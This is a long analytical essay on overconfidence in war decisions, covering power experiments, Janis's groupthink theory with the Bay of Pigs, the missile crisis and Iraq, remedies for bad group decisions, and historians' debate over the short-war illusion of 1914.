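Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022), in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, used machine learning on the speech of company chief executives to find markers they had not expected. According to Selten, the results suggest that algorithms can tell hubristic speech from other speech. But the algorithm learns from examples that people have already labelled as hubristic or not, so if those labels reflect hindsight or dislike, its classifications will too.

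### Does power create confidence, or do confident people win power?

Unlike biographies, experiments can assign power at random. The psychologist Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five experiments in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012). In some, participants recalled having power over others. In another, the researchers assigned them to powerful or less powerful roles. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident, and they lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent at the task over which they had power.

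This is more direct evidence that power can cause overconfidence than any of the diagnoses or language studies. But recalling a powerful moment may remind people of a success, which could raise their confidence by itself. A few minutes of feeling powerful are also very different from years in government, during which a leader might become more arrogant or learn from mistakes.

The result for people who felt incompetent suggests that visible failure might restrain a powerful leader. Freedman argues that supreme leaders are cut off from the effects of their decisions and that their position encourages advisers to flatter them. If so, such leaders may be the least likely to hear about their failures, even though they most need to.

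Leaders could be overconfident more often than their rivals even if power changed nobody, because overconfidence might help people win office. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are overconfident, and each of them is three times as likely to win as each of the others. There is then a 43 percent chance that the winner is overconfident. A biographer who studied only winners might conclude that holding office caused a trait that had helped them reach it.

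Owen told The Psychologist in an interview that people with hubris syndrome had had "normal" personalities, but in his 2011 afterword he wrote that they often had hubristic traits long before they held power. Selten thinks that most of them functioned very well beforehand, because people who openly show contempt and overwhelming self-confidence find it hard to win elections. But ambitious people may hide their contempt until they no longer need votes.

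Power and selection may also work together. *Power and Autistic Traits*, a review that discusses Owen's idea, suggests that power often strengthens tendencies that were already stronger than average. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership*, a comparison of Hitler, Putin and Trump, likewise treats narcissism as a contributor to hubris, but acknowledges that researchers have not established exactly how the two are related.

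The Psychologist reported that Owen and Davidson saw the most immediate hope in political safeguards against hubris, such as the two-term limit on American presidents. Selten wants a worldwide ban on leaders holding power for more than eight years. Such limits would help if overconfidence grows with time in office, but they would do little about leaders who were already overconfident when they arrived. An eight-year limit would not have kept Bush or Blair from invading Iraq, since Bush was in his first term and Blair was in his sixth year.

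## Studies of group decisions and groupthink

A head of government rarely decides on war alone. Advisers can point out the flaws in an overconfident leader's plan, but they can also share his confidence or keep their doubts to themselves. The best-known explanation of why able advisers fail to speak up is groupthink, a theory the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s.

### Janis's theory

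Janis, in *Groupthink*, an early article on the idea, asked how some of the most talented men in American government could have approved the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He concluded that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. He expanded the argument into a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews how the theory developed and how researchers tested it. It works as a chain of causes:

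1. A close-knit group works in isolation from outsiders, under a leader who promotes his own plan, with no settled method for comparing options. In 1982 Janis added three more conditions: members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, for example after a recent failure.
2. These conditions lead members to seek agreement.
3. The search for agreement produces eight symptoms. Members share an illusion of invulnerability, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and think of the enemy as evil, weak or stupid. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for consent. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group.
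4. The group examines its plan badly. It considers few options, consults few experts and prepares no response to setbacks.
5. The badly examined plan is more likely to fail.

Several of these symptoms are forms of overconfidence or lead to it. A group that feels invulnerable overestimates its chance of success, and one that despises the enemy is likely to rank its own side too high. When members mistake each other's silence for consent, they take it as evidence that the plan is sound, which encourages overprecision.

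A hypothetical example shows how much self-censorship can reduce a leader's chance of hearing about a flaw in a plan. Suppose each of five advisers independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. The leader has an 83 percent chance of hearing about it if advisers always report what they notice, but only a 27 percent chance if each adviser who notices the flaw mentions it one time in five.

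### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that a few obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was too weak to dislodge the exiles, and that he could not suppress the uprisings they hoped to start. All three assumptions were wrong, and Janis found that no adviser had questioned the CIA's planners about them.

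The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, opposed the invasion in a memorandum but said little in meetings. The president's brother Robert told him the decision had been made and he should stop pressing the point. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three other officials. Kennedy himself asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately. When he asked his advisers to vote on the plan, he did not call on Schlesinger.

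The group also misread the military's advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the general who led their evaluation later said he had meant odds of about 30 percent. Anyone who took "fair" to mean "good" would have been too optimistic even without pressure from the group.

Eighteen months later, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy consulted many of the same people, in a committee known as ExComm, but changed how they worked. He told members to criticise every proposal instead of speaking only for their own departments. He brought in outside experts, had the committee split into smaller groups, and stayed away from some meetings so that his opinions would not influence the discussion. The committee compared an air strike with a naval blockade,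 Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles.

Janis argued that the new procedures explained the better decision, since the group's membership had hardly changed. But Kennedy was also more experienced by then, had reason to distrust confident military advice, and faced a nuclear-armed opponent.

Later research makes ExComm look less exemplary. In a 1989 reanalysis described by Esser, Clark McCauley divided the committee's work into two decisions. It quickly agreed that a military response was necessary, which he attributed to groupthink, and was careful only in deciding which kind. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) argues that the committee's members wrongly saw the missiles as part of a plot against West Berlin, and that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson as an appeaser for favouring a peaceful settlement.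 Kennedy also arranged part of the final settlement, a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, with only a few committee members.

Good procedures could not make up for missing facts either. During the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. There were about 42,000, and they had tactical nuclear weapons, so an invasion would have been far more dangerous than even a careful committee could have known.

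Historians have also questioned whether groupthink caused the Bay of Pigs. *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (Kramer, 1998) used declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs unavailable to Janis. Kramer concluded that Kennedy, and later Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam, judged their options mainly by the political damage each might do them. Cancelling the invasion could have made Kennedy look weak on communism. On this account, he might have approved it even if his advisers had told him frankly that it would probably fail.

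Gleijeses (1995), who studied the documents and interviewed participants, blames the Bay of Pigs failure on a misunderstanding. The CIA expected Kennedy to send American forces if the exiles were losing, while the White House believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. Both expected the plan to avoid disaster, but for incompatible reasons. They might have discovered this if they had spoken more frankly, so the misunderstanding fits Janis's account of poor scrutiny even if a wish for agreement did not cause it.

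### Tests across many crises

Janis built his theory from a few decisions whose results he knew, so it needed testing on others. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They scored each for seven signs of poor decision-making, such as a failure to consider alternatives, and asked outside experts to rate the results. Crises with more of these signs tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

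Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that Herek, Janis and Huth had relied on incomplete sources in their study of 19 crises. He used new evidence on the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, to challenge both their conclusions and their criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) returned to the case in the same journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. In the study of 19 crises, outside experts rated the outcomes, which made it harder for the researchers to favour their own theory. But the researchers judged each decision process from histories written by people who already knew how the crisis had ended.

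Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and had 21 experts rate the results. A group's structure and its handling of information were both related to how well its decision turned out. Stress and shortage of time made very little difference, although Janis had listed stress among the causes of groupthink.

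In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested each causal step in the theory of groupthink separately. They read historians' accounts of ten decisions. For each account, they sorted statements about the group from least to most accurate, then compared the result with the pattern expected in an ideal case of groupthink. According to Esser, the comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases.

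Their statistical analysis supported only part of his explanation:

| Proposed link | Support |
|---|---|
| Faults in structure and procedure lead to a search for agreement | Strong |
| The search for agreement leads to the symptoms | Strong |
| The symptoms lead to poor decision-making | Strong |
| A close-knit group leads to a search for agreement | Weak |
| A stressful situation leads to a search for agreement | Weak |

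Ten cases are very few for this kind of analysis, and the historians may have known Janis's theory. But McCauley also found that cohesion and time pressure did not predict groupthink, while isolation, similar-minded members and a leader who promoted his own plan did.

Two of the extra cases in Tetlock's study complicate any link between groupthink and war. Neville Chamberlain's policy of appeasing Nazi Germany fitted the groupthink pattern, so a group can also agree too readily on concessions. Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the pattern, but the mission failed and eight servicemen died, so a gamble can fail even when a government deliberates carefully.

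An earlier study by Tetlock, from 1979, comes closer to measuring overconfidence. He analysed public statements by leaders in Janis's cases and found that leaders in the groupthink cases praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases, but did not disparage their opponents more. That would fit a tendency to overestimate one's own strength rather than underestimate the enemy's. But the statements were public, so the leaders may have been trying to sound confident.

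### Groups in the laboratory

Laboratory studies also found little sign that close-knit groups decide badly. In several studies, members of such groups censored themselves less than members of looser groups, perhaps because people speak more freely among friends. Janis himself had noted that members who feel accepted worry less about punishment for disagreeing, but he thought they might stop having critical thoughts.

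Leadership mattered more. In most of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups whose leaders pushed a solution discussed fewer facts or options than groups with neutral leaders. In one experiment, members went along with the leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. A head of government who announces a preference early may therefore mistake some advisers' deference for independent support.

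Cohesion did affect confidence in some studies. Marlene Turner and colleagues found in 1992 that close-knit groups were more confident in their decisions and thought them less risky. In an earlier experiment by Michael Callaway and Esser, the groups that reported the most cohesion were the most confident, but groups with moderate cohesion made the best decisions. These effects are closer to overconfidence than most of those measured in groupthink research, but the studies were small and used very different tasks. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in Janis's model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few.

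### Do groups correct hawkish biases?

Members of a group could correct each other's biases or reinforce them. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion often moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured, an effect called group polarisation. Discussion may therefore make a cabinet more warlike if most of its members already lean towards war, or more cautious if most are already cautious.

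Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They ran three large experiments in which members of the public made foreign policy choices alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader. They studied three biases that could make people favour force:

- Reactive devaluation, one of the biases Kahneman and Renshon described, makes people undervalue an opponent's offers.
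- The intentionality bias makes people readier to see harm as deliberate, so a government may treat an accident as an attack.
- Risk-seeking over losses makes people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Suppose that withdrawing from a war would certainly cost 0.40, while fighting on has an even chance of costing nothing or 0.90. Fighting on costs 0.45 on average, but many people would prefer it.

Groups were as biased as individuals. Neither diverse nor uniform groups reduced the biases significantly, and both showed similar levels of bias, but diverse groups were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea that groups are a cure-all for bad decisions (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

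None of the three biases is overconfidence. Someone who gambles to avoid a loss, for example, may know the odds exactly. The experiments therefore show that discussion does not automatically remove bias, but they do not show that it leaves leaders' estimates of victory unchanged. Groups can improve such estimates under the right conditions. In the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament with which Friedman compared his officials, volunteers randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. Unlike war cabinets, they answered questions with clear answers and received scores for accuracy.

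Advisers' opinions also seem to influence what real presidents do. Kertzer (2022) presented a study of 2,881 deliberations between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, which used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,073 officials were. The published version, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), reports that presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) found that the structure of a president's advisory team helped explain how much violence the United States used, after accounting for the balance of power. But presidents choose their advisers, and may choose hawks because they already expect to fight.

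### The decision to invade Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but he had no significant stockpiles. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed a "group think" dynamic in the intelligence agencies. Analysts had presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, read ambiguous evidence as proof of them, and played down evidence against them. The agencies did not use their procedures for challenging such assumptions, which included devil's advocates and outside review teams.

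The committee used the term more loosely than Janis had. The analysts worked in many separate agencies, and some openly disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department rejected a key piece of evidence for it. Overestimating an enemy's weapons also differs from overestimating one's own side, and should make a government more careful about invading.

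American leaders judged the battle in Iraq fairly well but were seriously overconfident about what would follow. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said in February 2003 that the war could last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. Baghdad fell three weeks after the invasion began. Military planners assumed in August 2002 that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006, according to slides later obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The actual number was more than 130,000.

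Some officials made better estimates before the war. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators in February 2003 that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called such figures "wildly off the mark", and said it was hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilise Iraq than to conquer it. In January, American intelligence analysts had warned of a deeply divided society whose groups might fight each other unless an occupying force stopped them. Wolfowitz's government already had this evidence, so we can judge him overconfident without relying on hindsight.

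Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reached a similar conclusion in 2016. It rejected Tony Blair's testimony that nobody could have known in advance how difficult Iraq would become, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. It found that ministers should have discussed the policy together at several points but did not. It also found that Blair had overestimated his ability to influence American decisions, an error close to the illusion of control.

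Groupthink is one explanation for why the warnings had so little effect, and another is that George W. Bush had decided early and did not want the decision tested. Richard Haass, then the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled that when he raised doubts in July 2002, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice told him to save his breath because the president had made up his mind. That same month, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported to Blair after a visit to Washington that officials there regarded war as inevitable and had hardly discussed its aftermath. Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence assessments on Iraq, wrote in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that no policymaker asked him for an assessment until a year after the war began.

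The evidence that Bush decided early is stronger than the evidence of groupthink among his senior advisers. These witnesses describe a government that hardly discussed whether to invade, whereas Janis's theory is about groups that suppress their doubts while meeting to choose a policy. The two explanations can overlap, since advisers who know what the president wants may censor themselves. But the remedies differ, because a better-run meeting would achieve little if the president had already decided.

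An early decision does not explain why the planners expected such a cheap occupation, because leaders who were set on war could still have prepared for a long and costly occupation. Perhaps they avoided estimates that might have weakened support for the invasion, or sincerely believed that Iraqis would welcome them. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, points to the balance of experience between a president and his advisers. An inexperienced president such as Bush finds it hard to supervise experienced advisers, who may take more risks because they expect him to trust them.

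### What Saddam's officials told him

Saddam had also misjudged the war. He had expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion, and thought the Americans would not accept the casualties needed to reach Baghdad, according to *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray. The paper describes what American military researchers learned after the invasion from seized documents and interviews with dozens of captured Iraqi officials.

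Few people dared to correct Saddam Hussein. According to one of his former ministers, Saddam asked his cabinet for candid advice in 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily to make peace easier, and Saddam had him killed. By 2003 officials were routinely telling Saddam that weapons projects were succeeding when they were not. On 2 April that year a Republican Guard commander, Raad Hamdani, warned that the main American force was approaching Baghdad from the south. His superiors relayed Saddam's view that this was a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan, but American tanks entered Baghdad three days later.

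These witnesses had reasons to blame a fallen dictator and excuse their own silence, but other evidence suggests that fear had a real effect. Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that Saddam relaxed his control over the army from 1986, allowing more realistic training and more honest reporting, and that the same army then fought much better against Iran.

A ruler whose officials fear him always loses information, but he becomes overconfident only if he does not discount their reports enough. Suppose 50 of a dictator's 100 battalions are ready to fight. Commanders of ready battalions say so, but only one in five commanders of unready battalions admits it. The dictator therefore hears that 90 are ready. If he believes this, he greatly overestimates his army. If he knows how often his commanders lie, he can work out that probably only 50 of the 90 are ready, but he still cannot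 tell which. A ruler who has frightened his officials into flattery may not realise how much they are hiding, and so may discount their reports too little.

### Testing the remedies

Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, assign a devil's advocate, and have independent groups study the same question. He also proposed a "second-chance" meeting where everyone states their remaining doubts before the final decision.

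Some experimental evidence supports devil's advocacy. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups of management students analyse a business problem. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. A leader who values harmony may therefore abandon the practice even if it works.

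Sincere dissent seems to work better than playing devil's advocate. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with a member who played devil's advocate. A related experiment found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Dissent can also become a harmless routine, as it did in Lyndon Johnson's government. When his aide Bill Moyers arrived at a meeting, Johnson would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Moyers could object as long as he did not challenge the basic assumptions of the Vietnam War.

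Making people answer for their decisions is another option. In experiments that Esser reviews, Dutch researchers told some groups they would have to account for what they decided. In one experiment, these groups found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. In another, they were less confident in their own effectiveness. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the groups were overconfident before. Leaders also answer to voters already, and voters may punish a humiliating compromise more than a popular war.

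Independent teams can help if they add information or assumptions that the first group lacked, but their value depends on who selects them. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military power. The organisers chose members who already thought the agency was too complacent, and the panel concluded that the threat was greater than the agency had estimated. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The historian Anne Cahn later put the real number at 235.

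## The archives on 1914 and the short-war illusion

Several of the soldiers and ministers who advised Europe's rulers before 1914 warned of the dangers of a great war, but their governments went to war anyway. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined after German troops entered Belgium on 4 August. The war lasted more than four years and killed over nine million soldiers.

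Historians long blamed a short-war illusion, the belief that the coming war would be brief, and Johnson made 1914 one of the cases for his thesis about positive illusions. But people have used the phrase for three different claims:

- Leaders expected a short war.
- Leaders planned for a short war because they doubted that they could win a long one.
- Leaders overrated their chances of victory.

An invented example shows how a general staff can plan for a short war without expecting one. Suppose it gives itself a 40 percent chance of beating its enemy within weeks, and a 15 percent chance of winning the long war that will follow if it fails. It thinks a long war more likely than a short one, and puts its overall chance of victory at 49 percent. But it will put everything into the quick campaign, so a historian who finds its plans may wrongly conclude that it expected a short war. Whether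 the staff is overconfident depends on whether the evidence justified those two estimates.

### The case for false optimism

The historian Lancelot Farrar popularised the idea of a short-war illusion with a 1972 article on German strategy in the first five months of the war. According to Morgan-Owen's *Imagined War* (2025), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it was the standard view by the 1980s. On this view, optimism makes war more likely because leaders who expect three months of fighting instead of four years will fight over smaller prizes and disagreements. The American think tank CSBA still explains 1914 this way in *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*.

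Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, attributed the optimism to a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage, which he called the "cult of the offensive". This belief became more common in Europe even though machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, as several recent wars had shown.

Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that faster-firing weapons help the attacker. If 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute. At ten shots each per minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

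Foch's calculation leaves out the fact that attackers are easier to hit than entrenched defenders. Suppose one shot in 100 hits a man crossing open ground, but only one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench. During a ten-minute advance, the attackers would lose about 100 men at the slower rate of fire and about 900 at the faster one.

Van Evera describes five dangers that arise when governments believe attack is easy. They pursue more aggressive policies, because conquest looks easy and their own borders look unsafe. They see a greater advantage in mobilising or striking first, and they are more tempted to attack a rival before it grows stronger. They also take more diplomatic risks and keep more secrets. During the July crisis, the French commander Joseph Joffre warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

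Belief in the power of attack is only partly optimism, because a government that holds it has high hopes for its own offensives but also fears those of other countries. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

The cult of the offensive could cause war even between governments with identical beliefs. Suppose A and B both believe that whichever of them attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning the province. With 0.10 subtracted for the losses of war, each expects 0.55 from striking first. Together they want 1.10 of a province worth 1, so no division satisfies both. If defenders actually have the advantage, both governments overestimate the attacker's chances, but neither thinks it is stronger than the other.

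Van Evera also quotes Germans who were plainly too hopeful about their own side. One general expected to defeat France in two weeks, then defeat Russia, then march to the Balkans and restore order. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted in February 1914 that fear of the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to defend France, but Britain joined the war. As late as 3 August, the chief of the General Staff hoped that Belgium would come to an understanding with Germany once it saw how serious its position was, but Belgium resisted.

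Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, asked why armies planned to attack when the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown the strength of entrenched defenders. He blamed weak civilian control. Offensive plans promise decisive victories, which bring an army prestige, money and independence, so generals tend to prefer such plans when they write their own doctrine. If Snyder is right, the interests of military organisations explain much of the optimism without the need for a universal human illusion.

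The political scientist Scott Sagan objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that governments also needed offensives to protect their allies. If Russia had waited behind its fortresses, Germany could have sent almost its whole army against France. An attack that looks reckless for one country may therefore have been sensible for its alliance.

### What generals and ministers wrote

Förster (1995), in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, attacked the short-war illusion as a myth, and he returned to the subject in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999). He argued that leading German soldiers privately feared a long war but were willing to risk one, partly because their high position in society depended on their claim that they could deliver victories. Herwig (2002), in *Germany and the short-war illusion*, came to a similar conclusion, which he thought revealed a "much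 darker side to Berlin's decision for war". William Mulligan's *Armageddon* (2019) examined how politicians imagined a general European war. Drawing on this research, Morgan-Owen concludes that there was no consensus among leaders in any of the countries involved that the war would be short.

**Germany.** In 1890 the retired field marshal Helmuth von Moltke warned the German parliament that the next war might last seven years, or thirty. His nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, became chief of the General Staff in 1906 and led the army into war in 1914. In a private letter of January 1905, the younger Moltke wrote that he had told the Kaiser, when they discussed the post, that nobody could know whether one man could direct such large armies. He had also said that the next war would be a long one between peoples, and that no single battle would decide it.

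Moltke's widow published this letter in *Erinnerungen* (1922) to defend him against those who blamed him for Germany's defeat, so it should be read with caution. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, calls the edition "thoroughly unreliable" because the widow chose and edited its contents. She had most reason to keep passages that showed his foresight.

However, Moltke's actions suggest that he took a long war seriously. Stein (2021) reports in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, another entry in 1914-1918-online, that Moltke tried to build up long-term supplies until the War Ministry stopped him. Moltke also dropped his predecessor's plan to invade the Netherlands, so that Germany could import goods through a neutral neighbour if Britain blockaded its coast. This left his armies a narrower route through Belgium and forced him to plan an immediate attack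 on the fortress of Liège. He would have had little reason to accept these disadvantages if he had been sure of winning in six weeks.

Other Germans did expect a short war. Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, was convinced that Germany could defeat France within weeks, and many of his pupils on the General Staff thought that a war between armies of millions had to be short. Officials in the War Ministry agreed, because they thought that modern economies were too fragile to sustain a long war and that whoever lost the early battles would give up. Their reasoning shows that a person could expect a war to be both terribly destructive and short, so predictions of catastrophe are not enough to show that someone expected years of fighting.

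**France.** Foch praised the offensive, but in the same pre-war book he wrote that Napoleon had begun an age of national wars that would absorb all of a nation's resources. Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre did not expect his opening attacks to win the war, but meant them to tie down German troops while Russia advanced from the east, and eventually to convince German leaders that they had to negotiate. Joffre kept his strategic intentions largely to himself, so historians have to infer some of this from his plans and France's promises to Russia. Émile Driant, a member of parliament, was less cautious, declaring in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war.

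Russian planners could accept that a war might be long and still expect too much of their own army or their allies. General Mikhail Alekseev, one of the main planners, wrote that a protracted struggle in the east would be "dangerous and disadvantageous" for Germany, so he could see a long war as an opportunity. But the Russian general staff's secret magazine predicted in 1913 that Austria-Hungary's multinational army would fall apart after its first great defeats. That army suffered enormous losses in 1914 but, with German help, fought on until 1918. Some people in Russia and France also thought Britain could end the war within four months by cutting off Germany's overseas trade.

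On 15 August 1914 Winston Churchill, the British minister responsible for the navy, sent the cabinet a new shipbuilding programme and noted that it should review the position "after the first six months of war". The navy ordered ships that would not enter service until mid-1915 at the earliest. Spending money on such ships is better evidence of what leaders expected than a speech. But Churchill wrote eleven days after Britain declared war, so his minute shows what he expected by then and not necessarily what ministers had believed when they decided to fight.

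According to his own record, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the Austrian ambassador on 23 July 1914 that a war between four great powers would cause European credit and industry to collapse. Grey wanted to restrain Austria-Hungary, so he had a reason to sound pessimistic. His prediction of economic ruin is also compatible with a short war.

The most famous evidence for the illusion is the phrase "over by Christmas". Morgan-Owen cites Stuart Hallifax's 2010 article on British opinion for the finding that the phrase spread after the war began, as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted. Hopes of a short war also helped new soldiers to cope. Neither use of the phrase is evidence of what cabinets believed in July.

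Italy entered the war in May 1915 and Romania in August 1916, when everybody could see what the war was like. Their governments cannot have shared a pre-war illusion about modern battle, so leaders could decide to fight without one. They could still have overrated their own prospects. Romania's army attacked Austria-Hungary, and the Central Powers took Bucharest a little over three months later.

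The documents support Morgan-Owen's modest conclusion. There was no consensus among leaders that the war would be short, but that does not mean most of them expected a long one. Neither expectation shows whether they overrated their chances of winning.

### Did planners believe what they needed to believe?

In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber (2007) drew a much stronger conclusion from the new research. He argued that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knew that it would "almost certainly be long and bloody", and had not misjudged modern warfare. His main target was defensive realism, the theory that states mostly want security and often fight because measures that protect one state threaten another. Van Evera and Snyder had made 1914 a central case for that theory. Snyder replied to Lieber, and the two continued the argument, in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History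 of World War I* (2008).

Lieber's "almost certainly" may be true of Moltke, but not of the War Ministry or Schlieffen's pupils. His account is also compatible with a subtler kind of overconfidence. Snyder argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) that planners tend to see what is necessary as possible.

Applied to Germany, the argument is that a planner concludes his country cannot win a long war against France and Russia together, so it must win quickly if it is to win at all. Because his career and his army's reputation depend on there being some way to win, he examines the quick plan less critically than he would a plan he did not need. He becomes more confident in it than the evidence warrants, although he still dreads what will happen if it fails. If this is right, fear of a long war would be a cause of overconfidence about a short campaign, and letters full of foreboding would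 not refute the older view.

Some features of German planning fit this account. Schlieffen's memorandum of December 1905 called for destroying the French army about forty days after mobilisation, and relied on units that Germany did not have. Nobody worked out the second half of the plan, the war against Russia. According to Stein, German planners also underestimated their opponents, made poor economic preparations and had no joint plan for the army and the navy. In 1913 the naval staff tested an attack on the British fleet in home waters. The exercise ended with the German fleet annihilated, but the navy never developed an alternative.

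Poor preparation does not prove optimism, however. Germany had no body that coordinated military, political and economic planning. The constitution left that job to the Kaiser, who could not do it. The War Ministry answered to a chancellor who wanted to limit army spending. A government organised like this could have failed to prepare for a long war even if every general expected one.

A decision made during the war gives clearer support to Snyder's idea, because it came with a forecast. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, promised that unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany was falling behind its enemies in resources and badly needed such a weapon. The submarines at first sank roughly as much shipping as he had predicted, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war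 against Germany. For 1914, historians would need similar evidence of how likely Moltke and his staff thought a quick victory was, but soldiers at the time seldom stated probabilities.

### The Rubicon theory and July 1914

Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney proposed another way to reconcile the gloomy documents with the confident ones. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), they asked why governments that are fearful in peacetime so often become confident on the eve of war. The title refers to the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war.

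Their answer comes from experiments on how people think before and after a decision. People tend to weigh their options fairly evenly while they are still choosing. Once they have chosen, they turn to carrying out the decision, pay less attention to information against it, and feel more in control of events. In 1995 Shelley Taylor, who had helped introduce the idea of positive illusions, and the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer reported experiments in which students planning how to carry out a personal decision showed stronger positive illusions than students still deliberating about one.

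Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders make the same mental shift when they come to believe war is imminent, whether or not they wanted it. They lose interest in compromise when they need it most, and may adopt riskier war plans. A government could therefore judge the danger well for years, then become overconfident in its final week of peace.

Some evidence from 1914 appears to fit the short-war illusion. During the July crisis, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. In early August the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees". But on 28 July, in a memorandum on the political situation, Moltke predicted a war that would destroy the culture of almost all of Europe for decades.

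But these statements came from different people addressing different audiences. The Kaiser was encouraging soldiers who were about to risk their lives, so he was unlikely to tell them to expect four years of war. To test the theory, historians need private estimates that the same person made before and after committing to war.

Moltke is the closest case, but he does not fit Johnson and Tierney's prediction well. On 1 August, after the Kaiser had ordered mobilisation, a telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser wanted to halt the attack in the west and send the whole army against Russia. Moltke insisted that nobody could improvise such a change, and the two men quarrelled until it became clear later that evening that Britain had made no such offer. Moltke's widow wrote that he was a different man afterwards and that his confidence was shaken.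 She wanted to blame the Kaiser for her husband's later failure, so her account may exaggerate, but it describes a loss of confidence when Johnson and Tierney predict a rise.

The quarrel also shows that two effects the theory links can occur separately, since Moltke had stopped considering alternatives without becoming more confident. The Kaiser was still looking for alternatives after he had ordered mobilisation, and Bethmann had urged Vienna to accept mediation only two days before that order.

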